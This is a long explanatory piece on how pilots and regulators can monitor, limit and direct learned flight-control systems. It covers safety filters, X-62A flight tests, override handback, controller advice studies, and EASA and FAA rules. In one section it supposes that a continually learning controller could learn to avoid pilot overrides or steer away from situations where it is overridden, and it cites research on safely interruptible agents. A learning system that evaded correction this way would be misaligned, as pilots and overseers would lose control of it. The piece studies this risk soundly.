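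A bound doesn't help if it allows the wrong action. One of the 16 advisories is an instruction to descend, which could be disastrous if the other aircraft is below. At Nagoya the autopilot put the A300-600 badly out of trim without exceeding the stabilizer's limits. A useful bound, such as a minimum height above the terrain, therefore has to depend on the situation, and a separate monitor may have to enforce it. Engineers also have to look for situations in which the bounds are not enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to search for likely failures of ACAS X prototypes in simulation.

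Bounds on a learned system's behavior can prevent some disasters, but even a perfect bound shows pilots only what the system won't do. That may be enough if the system intervenes rarely and briefly. If it flew the whole descent, the crew would also have to plan around it, for example to tell a controller when they would start down. For that, they would need the system to show its intended path for the next few minutes and point out any change.

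### Pilots and machines watching each other

Systems that learn from data may make it easier to meet Billings's principle that automation should monitor the pilot. He suggested software that compares pilots' actions with a model of what they should be doing, but knew of such models only in research. A system trained on thousands of ordinary flights could supply one. It might detect an odd combination of speed, height and flap setting that no engineer had thought to write a rule for. Endsley expects AI that works as a teammate to monitor people's performance and offer help without being asked.

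Emergencies are rare in records of ordinary flights, however, so the monitor might be least reliable when a crew is doing something unusual for a good reason. It should therefore prompt pilots to confirm an action before it tries to stop them, as Billings wanted automation to do when a pilot was about to shut off the fuel to both engines.

Monitoring in the other direction gets harder. Billings noted that on most critical systems, two or three computers do the same calculation, and comparing their results reveals any disagreement. Copies of the same program all make the same software errors, whether engineers wrote the program or trained it, so some aircraft use dissimilar software. Networks trained separately could still share a gap if they learned from the same data. Separate teams writing programs by hand can make the same mistakes too, but they can at least compare their specifications.

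### Three views of the old lessons

Sidney Dekker and David Woods think the old lessons matter more as systems gain authority and autonomy. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) returns to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which can't detect when their model of the world is wrong. Such a machine acts correctly for a situation that doesn't exist, as MCAS did on both 737 MAX flights that crashed, when it lowered the nose in response to a false reading. People can correct such a mistake only if they can see what the system is doing and redirect it in time.

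Engineers wrote MCAS by hand, so the accidents are not direct evidence about learned systems. Many engineers would also say that MCAS had an ordinary defect, reliance on one sensor, with an ordinary remedy. Dekker and Woods reply that treating each accident as a separate defect hides the general risk. The engineers are right about the MAX in that comparing two sensors deals with a false reading from one of them. But a learned system in a situation unlike its training may respond wrongly even when both sensors are accurate and agree. This is the best reason to think the old lessons matter more for learned systems.

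Endsley agrees that the old problems remain, but thinks learning adds new ones. People learn what to expect from a system by using it, so when the system is retrained, their expectations may be out of date without their knowing it. She recommends refresher training for users when a system changes, displays that show how well it can handle the current situation, and tests of each changed version with users before its release. The National Academies' committee also expected people to have considerable difficulty understanding systems that learn and change.

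Endsley's recommendations are a useful addition to Billings, who mostly wanted to avoid the problem by keeping decision-making systems from adapting. Freezing a network between releases follows his advice, and her tests would cover each release. But testing every version with pilots is expensive and could delay an update that fixes a known danger. Her claim that people understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive is too general, since a more capable system may also behave more consistently. Some of her examples of what AI couldn't do in 2023 are dated, but her advice about changed versions doesn't depend on them.

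A third view is that the principles matter less as aircraft become able to fly without a pilot. Endsley says many engineers hold a related belief, that automation makes the human's job easier and less essential. Billings himself made the best argument for the third view when he asked whether it might be easier and cheaper to build highly reliable machines that did the whole job. Bainbridge's work strengthens that argument, because if people are bad at watching automation and taking over from it, a designer could solve the problem by not giving them those tasks.

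Billings's principles can't refute this view, because he excluded fully autonomous aircraft from his concept. If pilotless airliners had fewer accidents than crewed ones in comparable service, the safety case for keeping a pilot on board would be weak. But an aircraft with a pilot on the ground is not autonomous in Billings's sense, so his principles would still apply to its automation.

A remote pilot who supervises several aircraft has the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people did badly, with more to track and no way to feel an aircraft move. Controllers need to know what an aircraft will do if its radio link fails, and someone has to decide whether a retrained version of a learned system is fit to fly.

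These people may also get the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A supervisor watching ten aircraft with only a stop button would be in that position. Billings's argument that responsibility requires authority applies to that supervisor as much as to a captain.

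## How can a pilot direct a learned system?

A trained network may have no modes for a pilot to select, so designers need to plan how the pilot can direct it without switching it off. They can limit its commands, let the pilot take over some or all of its work, or let the pilot set its goals.

### Limits in training and in flight

Suppose a learned controller must keep an aircraft above a certain altitude, the floor. Its designers could subtract points in training whenever the aircraft goes below the floor, but other gains can outweigh that penalty. In a made-up example, if breaking the floor loses 1,000 points and a lower path gains two points by saving fuel, training will favor the lower path as long as it breaks the floor on fewer than one flight in 500.

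Constrained training fixes the acceptable rate instead. The training program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep expected violations within a limit d:

maximize E[reward] subject to E[violations] ≤ d

One common method raises the penalty automatically until the policy meets the limit. If d is one violation in 10,000 flights, the penalty in this example has to reach 20,000 points. The limit still applies to an average over simulated flights, so it can't guarantee that a particular flight stays above the floor. The pilot also can't move the floor unless the designers made its altitude an input to the policy and trained with many values.

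A run-time filter works during the flight and is a form of run-time assurance. The policy proposes a command, and the filter picks the closest command that meets a safety condition. Here the command u is a rate of climb, which is negative in a descent, and h is the height above the floor in feet:

minimize (u − u_policy)² subject to u ≥ −0.1h

The aircraft may therefore descend at no more than 0.1h feet per second. At 500 feet above the floor the limit is 50 feet per second, so a commanded descent of 25 feet per second passes unchanged. At 100 feet the filter cuts the same command to 10 feet per second. If the policy keeps commanding 25, the filter begins to act at 250 feet. The aircraft then takes about nine seconds to sink to 100 feet and another 23 to reach 10 feet, and it never reaches the floor.

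Engineers call a function like h, used this way, a control barrier function. Filters based on one often solve a small optimization problem repeatedly during flight, which can be too slow for a controller that updates very rapidly. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that gives the solution directly. In the floor example, the formula is just the smaller of the policy's descent rate and 0.1h.

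A pilot can understand the floor without knowing anything about the network, and could raise or lower it with a knob, much like the selected altitude on today's mode control panel.

### When limits conflict or the model is wrong

The example assumes that the aircraft changes its descent rate at once. Staying on the limit at 1,000 feet above the floor takes an upward acceleration of 10 feet per second squared, almost a third of gravity. An airliner can do that, but the filter has to allow time for the controls to act. The filter also relies on its sensors. If the altimeter reads 100 feet too high, the filter will level the aircraft off 100 feet below the floor.

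Limits can also conflict. Suppose rising terrain raises the floor at 30 feet per second. When the aircraft is 50 feet above the floor, the same condition now requires a climb of at least 25 feet per second, but the engines can sustain only 20 feet per second before the aircraft starts to slow toward a stall. No command meets both limits, so the optimization has no solution. Someone must have decided beforehand which limit to relax and by how much, as the A320's designers had when they chose between a stall and a hard landing before Bilbao.

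A better filter would have turned the aircraft away earlier, while it still had an escape. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built such a filter and flew it on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Their filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now. It finds the smallest margin to any of the limits during that turn, and blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

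command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β × margin)

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup maneuver has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control shifts. For example, λ might be 0.25 when the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second toward forbidden airspace and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. The aircraft then rolls toward the forbidden airspace at 12.5 degrees per second.

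In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points over five flights. The pilot tried to break through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the edge of a closed area, sometimes several at once, and the filter kept the aircraft within these limits. The force on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the filter's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed gently up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. A sharper blend would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limit.

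The filter did not limit airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. An aircraft can stay within all the filter's limits and still be endangered by something the filter doesn't cover, as when an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled in 1979 while holding its rate of climb. The mathematical guarantee is also limited to a simplified aircraft without wind.

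In these tests, a human pilot gave the commands, not a learned policy. A pilot trying to break the limits is a fairly demanding substitute, but a network might fail differently, for instance by switching its commands back and forth faster than a hand can move.

### Taking over all or part of the work

The X-62A's older protection monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He found this disconcerting but trusted the protection. An airline pilot who first experienced a trip in service might well grab the controls during the recovery, so training would have to include the maneuver.

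A monitor can switch to a simpler controller that engineers understand better, instead of handing control to a person. It has to switch while that controller can still recover the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 50 feet per second, and the simple controller takes two seconds to respond and then slows the descent by 8 feet per second each second. The aircraft loses 100 feet during the delay and about 156 more while it levels off (50² / 16). It needs about 256 feet in total, so a monitor that waits until 200 feet above the floor switches too late.

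Engineers can also run a learned controller and a conventional one together. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) describes simulated recoveries of an F-18 from unusual attitudes. A trained network contributed a bounded part of the command, a conventional controller supplied corrections, and a final filter limited how far and how fast the control surfaces could move. The combination gave the best overall tradeoff in the trials. But limits on control surfaces are weaker than limits on the flight path, and they would not have helped at Nagoya.

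Pilots often want to control only part of the flying themselves, such as steering around a cloud by hand while the automation manages altitude and speed. A conventional autopilot has separate control loops for steering, altitude and speed. A single network that commands bank, pitch and thrust together may have learned to hold altitude only at the bank angles it commands itself. Its designers would have to train it with a human flying each axis in turn, or train a separate policy for each axis. The cockpit would also have to show clearly who controls what. On Aeroflot 593, a silent light did not make this clear to the crew.

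### A learned controller and a held control

Many conventional controllers add up the error over time, in what engineers call an integral term, so that a small lasting error eventually produces a large correction. The sum can keep growing while something prevents the controller from reducing the error. *Longitudinal dynamic modelling and control for a quad-tilt rotor UAV* (2024) describes how this happens when an actuator reaches its physical limit, and how the aircraft later overshoots as a result.

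A pilot holding the controls can have the same effect as the actuator's limit. If a pilot holds an aircraft 100 feet below the autopilot's target altitude for 20 seconds, the sum of the error over time reaches 2,000 foot-seconds. An autopilot that adds a degree of nose-up trim for every 400 foot-seconds will have added 5 degrees by the time the pilot lets go. The usual remedy, back-calculation, keeps resetting the sum to match what the actuator is doing.

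A learned controller can repeat this pattern even if it has no integral term to reset. If only gusts and faults kept the aircraft from following the controller's commands in training, the network may respond to a pilot's steady push as it would to a strong downdraft, with still more nose-up command. Engineers can give the network an input that indicates when a pilot is overriding it and include such episodes in training. They can also add a simple rule outside the network that stops the trim while the pilot pushes, which is easier to check.

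An override can cause problems even after the pilot returns control to the learned system. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying to a destination past other aircraft, with incomplete and sometimes outdated traffic data. The drone's policy was recurrent, meaning that it kept a memory of what it had observed. At times a supervisor replaced the policy's turns with its own and then returned control, after which collisions were more likely. During the interruption, the memory kept updating from maneuvers the policy had not chosen, and afterward it held less usable information about the task. The policy then chose different turns, which led to more unfamiliar observations and prolonged the effect.

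The policy's inputs already included the turn rates the drone had actually flown, so telling it what the supervisor did may not be enough. The researchers tried three networks that took account of the interruption itself. The best had 74 percent fewer collisions after control returned than the ordinary recurrent network, and 69 percent fewer mission failures caused by interruptions, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. These are relative figures from a simulation in which the drone flew at one speed and one height. As Conrad and colleagues point out, a short-range avoidance system that works out each maneuver afresh from current traffic has no such memory to disturb, so it is the safer choice where it can do the job.

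An override can also leave the aircraft in a state outside the network's training data. For example, a pilot who has just recovered from another aircraft's wake may re-engage the policy at 50 degrees of bank when it was trained only up to 35. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), a robotics paper, proposes measuring how far a policy's observations are from its training data to help an operator decide when to take over. A cockpit system could use the same measure to block re-engagement and display "bank angle" as the reason. But a pilot who wants help would then have to keep flying by hand.

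Even in familiar conditions, re-engaging the policy can cause a jolt. If the pilot is holding the elevators 4 degrees nose-down and the policy's first command is 2 degrees nose-up, the elevators jump 6 degrees. Engineers can design the system to start from the pilot's setting and shift gradually to the policy's command over, say, three seconds.

Fading works badly when the pilot and the policy have different plans. If the pilot is going left around a storm and the policy would go right, the average of their commands goes straight through it. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) studied this kind of handover in driving, comparing an instant switch and a simple average of the commands with a method that used a learned model to move gradually from the human's action toward its own. The researchers then tested the learned method outside simulation. For a pilot, it may be enough to see the policy's planned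 path before giving it control.

### When the system keeps learning

Unlike a frozen network, which can't learn from a pilot's override, a network that keeps learning might learn to avoid being overridden. Suppose it is rewarded for arriving on time, and the pilot often takes over near a certain airport, which delays the flight. The network may then learn to stay away from that airport, or to behave in whatever way makes the pilot less likely to step in.

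Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that whether a system learns to avoid overrides depends on its learning method. The Q-learning algorithm values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever the pilot then does, and they proved that it is already safely interruptible in their sense. Sarsa, another algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, so an override lowers the value of whatever led up to it, but a small change to the algorithm corrects this. A manufacturer that freezes its networks still has to take care when it trains the next version on recorded flights, because the data will include the overrides.

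From 2006 to 2008, NASA flight-tested a neural network that kept learning. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the network improved pitch control when the aircraft had structural damage, but that the tests also raised concerns about unpredictable behavior in unexpected conditions and faults. In 2009 NASA began a new project aimed at simpler adaptive controllers and more thorough checks.

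### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A has also flown under learned control. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, described the first such flights, which used algorithms from four organizations and carried a safety pilot ready to take over. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the program went on to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. He writes that machine learning had been barred from flight-critical systems partly because it lacked independent control. On the X-62A, the safety pilots could independently disengage the agents.

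The pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that in 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the two pilots aboard switched between agents to compare them but never had to take over. The Air Force Secretary rode in the front seat on a flight in May 2024, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to FlightGlobal.

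This is good evidence that a well-protected aircraft can test learned agents safely, but weaker evidence about the agents themselves. With no pilot takeovers in 21 flights, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about one flight in eight (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The team also changed over 100,000 lines of software along the way, so the flights did not test one fixed system. The takeover count also excludes any automatic safety trips.

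The flights also took place under narrow conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and that teams worked through several stages of simulation before each live flight. Because nobody had to take over, the flights provide little evidence of how well a pilot could take control from an agent, or how the agent would behave when it got control back.

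### Telling the system what to aim for

Intent input lets pilots give a system a new goal or preference without having to do part of its work, as they would when overriding it. They might enter a goal, such as an arrival time, or a preference, such as staying north of a line of storms. Pilots already do some of this with the FMS, and calling a play is another version of it. A learned system could accept much looser instructions, but it will follow them reliably only if its training covered similar instructions.

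One option is to let the pilot adjust the weights the system uses to score its choices. Suppose a route planner adds the minutes of delay to w times the minutes of turbulence and picks the route with the lower total. Route A has 4 minutes of delay and 10 of turbulence, and route B has 12 and 2. At w = 0.5 the totals are 9 and 13, so the planner picks A. At w = 2 they are 24 and 16, so it picks B. The totals are equal at w = 1. A pilot could therefore turn the knob from 0.2 to 0.9 without changing the route, then turn it slightly further, past 1, and switch the planner to B. Labeling the knob "comfort" wouldn't prepare the pilot for that switch, but showing the delay and turbulence on both routes would.

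Speaking takes less effort than typing but leaves more room for misunderstanding. "Take us around the weather to the west" doesn't specify how far to stay from the storms, for how much of the route, or what to do if the controller refuses, so the system has to fill in the rest. The system may also mishear "ten thousand feet" as "eleven thousand feet." Both altitudes may be safe, in which case a safety filter would let the error through.

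Pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud so that the controller can catch such errors. A learned system could likewise show the pilot its interpretation of an instruction before it acts. For example, it might show a route that passes west of the storms, stays 20 miles clear of them, arrives nine minutes late and uses 900 pounds of extra fuel. This is management by consent. In Olson and Sarter's study, the changes pilots missed most were those they had not asked for, so the display should make these the most prominent.

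### Advice in a controller's own style

A system could learn what people want from their past decisions instead of asking them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested this idea in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, using simulations in which 16 professional air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft apart with the help of computer advice. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. Controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

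They still rejected their own past solutions 25 percent of the time, believing that a machine had produced them. Prejudice against computers or inconsistency in their own choices could explain this equally well. A controller who picks a favorite solution 85 percent of the time, and one alternative the rest of the time, will disagree with a randomly chosen past solution in about a quarter of cases (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26).

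In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied the rejections with 14 Swedish controllers in 2015. Each controller solved one test conflict four times. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one of four definitions of consistency, such as turning the same aircraft or passing behind the other one. A system that learns a person's style has to choose the right definition, and controllers often found it hard to explain their choices.

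The experiment's other results were mostly inconclusive. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so the researchers could not tell whether labeling the advice as human or automated made a difference. Two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, which is a bad sign for any arrangement that relies on consent. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 matched suggestions and 12 of 18 unmatched ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

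The European MAHALO project tested the idea again, with machine learning and more participants. Its researchers expected style matching and explanation to work together. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system with neither "stupid AI" and one with both "perfect AI." Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. It involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and produced usable data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: one based on their own solutions, one from a network trained on the whole group's solutions, and one from a system that had learned, without any controllers' data, to keep aircraft apart with short detours.

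The results were mixed. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimized advice than with advice in their own style. They also changed the separation it planned between aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, controllers clearly preferred the personal and group advice. One reason may be that the personal advice was not closely tailored to each controller. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a network for each controller, so the researchers worked out each person's style from patterns in the data.

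The distance between aircraft seems to have mattered more. The optimized advice was meant to keep aircraft six to eight miles apart in Italy and more than ten in Sweden, and controllers generally responded better to it when that distance was close to what they usually left. Explanations had no consistent effect, and if anything made controllers less willing to accept the advice. In the other Italian scenario, the fullest explanation included the planned distance. Controllers who usually left about that distance typically didn't change it (a median change of zero), while the others changed theirs by a median of 2.57 miles.

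The researchers conclude that personalization makes advice more acceptable, but their results are too mixed to support that. They are more convincing when they argue that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they reject the advice. They also suggest letting controllers set the separation distance themselves. They didn't test this, but one clearly labeled number seems more promising than an imitation of someone's habits, because it is easier to check and doesn't copy the person's mistakes.

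A pilot's personal style would probably be harder for a system to learn than a controller's. A controller solves many similar conflicts in a day, while a pilot may divert around storms a few times a month. Airline pilots also fly in pairs and change partners, so the system would have to choose whose style to follow.

### Choosing a channel

| Channel | Speed | Effort for the pilot | Guarantee | What the pilot must understand |
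|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | Takes effect before the flight | None | An average over simulated flights | What the limits are, and that they can fail |
| Run-time filter | Fractions of a second | Little, once someone has set the limits | Strong if the model, sensors and starting state are right | Where the limits are and when the filter is acting |
| Override | Seconds, plus the time to notice a problem | High, since the pilot or a simpler controller takes over the work | None from the network; depends on the pilot or fallback | The aircraft's state, who controls each axis, and when it is safe to hand back |
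| Intent input | Seconds to minutes | Low for speech or a knob, higher when checking the result | None, beyond any separate filter | How the system interpreted the instruction and what else will change |

These differences suggest using the channels together, because intent input is little use in the last ten seconds before a collision and a filter doesn't account for which airport the crew would prefer. On a descent toward high ground, for example, a filter can enforce a minimum height, the pilot can ask for a later or smoother descent, and the pilot can still override the system in situations that neither covers.

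The European SafeTeam project's report, *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology*, offers developers with little or no human factors training a way to plan such a combination. They first break the existing job into subtasks, then divide the work between people and the assistant, and finally look for risks in how the two would cooperate. The project aims for something like 80 percent of the results for 20 percent of the cost. It warns that the method will not ensure safety on its own and may need changes for an entirely new system. The method suits a company adding a learned planner to an existing cockpit better than one designing a new aircraft around a learned controller.

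Designers also have to decide whether the filter applies to the pilot. If it does, it acts as envelope protection and raises the same dispute over hard and soft limits. The X-62A's pilot kept partial control near the altitude limits and ended one test by taking over from the filter completely. A reasonable default is a hard limit for the network and a soft one for the pilot, since the filter is needed mainly because nobody can fully check the network. That default would give less protection to a crew that hasn't noticed its own mistake, like the one on the slow Air France A321. Pilots would also have to know that the same limit stops the automation but not them.

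## What do aviation regulators ask of learned systems?

A manufacturer that wants to put a learned system on an airliner has to show a regulator that the system is safe. Engineers normally do this for aircraft software by tracing it back to written requirements, but that method fits learned systems badly because nobody wrote a requirement for each thing a trained network does. EASA has published detailed proposals for dealing with this, but they had not been adopted as of September 2026.

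### Who holds authority

In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA classifies AI applications by who makes the decisions and who carries them out.

| Class | EASA's example | Who decides and acts | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | A better display of nearby traffic | The human | Work much as today |
| 1B, assistance | An assistant that recommends a diversion | The human, with the system's advice | Use the advice or ignore it |
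| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | The human or the system, with tasks divided in advance | Oversee the system and override it at any time |
| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | The human or the system, with tasks they can reassign in flight | The same, and also argue with its proposals |
| 3A, advanced automation | A drone system whose operator on the ground manages several aircraft | The system | Override it from a distance when needed |
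| 3B, advanced automation | A fully autonomous flight | The system | Nothing, because there is no user |

At Level 2, EASA foresees "a partial release of authority to the system," while the human remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and EASA concedes that accountability will need to be reconsidered. Billings could have accepted Levels 1 and 2, but Level 3B falls outside his definition of human-centered automation.

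Level 2 is broad enough to allow both management by consent and management by exception, so EASA leaves that choice to the designer. The pilot stays accountable either way.

EASA also limited how much could depend on a learned system. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. For supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples, EASA would not at first accept levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, it would accept only level D. It left reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy, for a later edition. A network with sole control of an airliner's flight path was therefore well outside what EASA was prepared to consider in 2024.

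Engineers can often assign a lower assurance level to one item if an independent item backs it up. EASA ruled this out for learned items, so a manufacturer that adds a run-time monitor to a learned controller still can't assign the controller a lower level. The rule is cautious for a technology with little service history, but it gives manufacturers less reason to build the kind of protection that worked on the X-62A.

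### Old principles, new objectives

EASA considers the European human error rule, CS 25.1302, a valid starting point for Level 1 and a base for Level 2 requirements. Many of the objectives EASA adds would have been familiar to Billings or Klein.

The idea that automation should explain itself comes from Billings's accountable automation. EASA wants a pilot to be able to use an explanation "to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action." The system should explain before it acts if the action affects how the crew flies the aircraft. EASA's example is a system that lowers the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanation when time is critical. It also counts what pilots learned about the system in training as a kind of explanation.

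EASA asks for "shared situation awareness" in collaborating systems. The system has to collect data about the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot, pass on what is relevant to the current task, and revise its assessment of the situation when the pilot asks. The last requirement is the most useful because a crew that knows a runway has just closed could correct the system's data and have it replan.

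Several other objectives are close to directability. The system must give the pilot time to check or veto a decision, and it must act on the pilot's rejection of a proposal. Pilots must be able to change the division of tasks during the flight. If they communicate with the system by voice, they must be able to turn the voice off. EASA says merely muting it during a degraded situation is "neither sufficient nor acceptable," and the system must then offer the same information another way.

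The system and the crew monitor each other, as Billings wanted. The system should warn the crew when it is operating in unsafe conditions, and the crew should have procedures for when the system's confidence is low. The system should also "detect poor decision-making by the end user" when time is short, possibly by analyzing the pilot's voice for stress. This is the most doubtful objective. EASA points out that one can judge a decision only by the information and goals the pilot had at the time, and a pilot in a real emergency will probably sound stressed while making a good decision.

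### How would a manufacturer show compliance?

EASA's example of a Level 2A system extends the flaps and landing gear during an approach. The manufacturer would first define the conditions the system is meant for, such as the range of speeds, weights and winds. It would then show that the training data represent those conditions well and that the network also performs adequately on data not used in training. EASA calls this learning assurance. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on a later edition of the concept paper, describes the defined conditions as a substitute for tracing each output to a requirement.

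The manufacturer can test some of the human factors objectives directly. To test override, it could have the system choose the wrong flap setting in a simulator and measure how long crews take to notice, whether they can stop it, and whether they lose anything else by doing so. To test the warning about unsafe conditions, it could simulate a stronger wind than the system was trained for. EASA also wants recorded data that would let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs in order and find where its work with the crew broke down. This requirement is the easiest to check, because an engineer could stage a failure and see whether a colleague can reconstruct it from the recording alone.

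Explanations need a more careful trial, in which crews would receive good and bad recommendations, some with explanations and some without. The explanations would pass if they helped crews reject the bad recommendations without rejecting more of the good ones. Asking pilots whether they found an explanation clear would be easier but, as the flight planning tool showed, less reliable.

Shared situation awareness is harder to measure. Researchers could pause the simulator, ask the pilot what the system will do next and compare the answer with the system's actual plan. That would reveal a bad mismatch, but only on the points the researchers thought to ask about. Nobody can test for "poor decision-making" until the manufacturer and EASA agree on which decisions count as poor.

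Like the human error rule, these objectives have no pass marks, and small trials could not show that a system met a very strict one. If 30 crews all override the system successfully, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. A trial of that size can expose a bad design, but it can't confirm a failure rate as low as one in a million approaches.

### From a concept paper to rules

The concept paper is not binding, though EASA can apply its contents to a particular certification project. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal rules in NPA 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, this first part covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general requirements to each area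 of aviation. That is a large job, because EASA's plan lists regulations on pilot and controller licensing, air traffic management, airports and ground handling, among others. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists the agency's recent work on AI but does not mention a second proposal.

EASA released a third edition of the concept paper for comment in June 2026, with comments closing on August 12. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, in which the user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026).

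The EU's AI Act affects these rules indirectly, because it mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. Article 108 amends that law so that new aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into account, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. One of those requirements, Article 14, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

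In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* notes that the Act only expects built-in constraints guaranteeing a response to human intervention "where appropriate." Stopping a system counts as intervention, so the Act's duty doesn't require directability.

It is hard to see how a Level 3 system could satisfy a duty of human oversight. According to mefby, the third edition proposes two ways. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the first one instead of a person. Remote oversight gives someone the job of taking over, which Bainbridge thought people did badly. Delegated oversight may be good engineering, and it resembles run-time assurance, but Article 14 requires oversight by people, and calling a second machine "human oversight" greatly stretches the term's meaning. It would be clearer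 for EASA to say that some systems will have no human oversight during flight, and then to argue about what evidence would justify that.

The essay also reports that EASA has become more flexible about assurance levels. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This answers the fair objection that certification has traditionally considered the consequences of equipment failure but not the accidents the equipment prevents. However, the manufacturer would have to estimate the safety benefit before the system had much of a service record.

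### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, is a much shorter document than EASA's and has no comparable levels of authority. Its most important distinction is between learned AI, which is frozen before it enters service, and learning AI, which continues to change. A regulator can examine and approve a frozen version once, but a system that keeps changing would need some form of continuing assurance. The FAA planned to start with lower-risk uses and to rely on existing aviation rules and industry standards as far as possible.

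The roadmap also warns against personifying AI. The FAA wants responsibility to stay with the people who design, build and operate a system, a position closer to Shneiderman's than to that of researchers who write about machine teammates. EASA uses the term "situation representation" for the information a machine holds about its situation, and says it does so to avoid personifying the machine, but it also predicts that AI systems "will soon become teammates." The choice of words makes little practical difference at Level 2, where neither regulator would hold the machine responsible for an accident.

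Manufacturers want to avoid preparing two different sets of evidence. A joint group from SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been writing a common standard, to be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard was still in preparation when EASA published its 2024 paper, which planned to use the group's progress to fill in EASA's own means of compliance. It covers how a company develops a learned system and gathers evidence about it. The standard could make approval more consistent, but it is not meant to determine whether the pilot's decision or the network's output should prevail when they conflict.

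### Flying with one pilot at the controls

The dispute over smaller crews shows what these requirements would mean on an airliner. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would fly the takeoff and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots might need only two. Airbus explored the idea for the A350 and Dassault for its Falcon 10X business jet.

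EASA commissioned a study of flights in which one pilot flies alone while the other rests. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone might become incapacitated or fall asleep, would need to use the toilet, and would have nobody to cross-check an action. The resting pilot might wake up groggy in the middle of an emergency.

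Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States, had campaigned against the idea and treated the study as support for their position. The unions have an interest in preserving pilots' jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate, but the hazards in the study don't depend on either interest. The study's conclusion is narrower than the unions' position because it concerns only current cockpits. A manufacturer could still try to show that a better cockpit makes up for the missing pilot.

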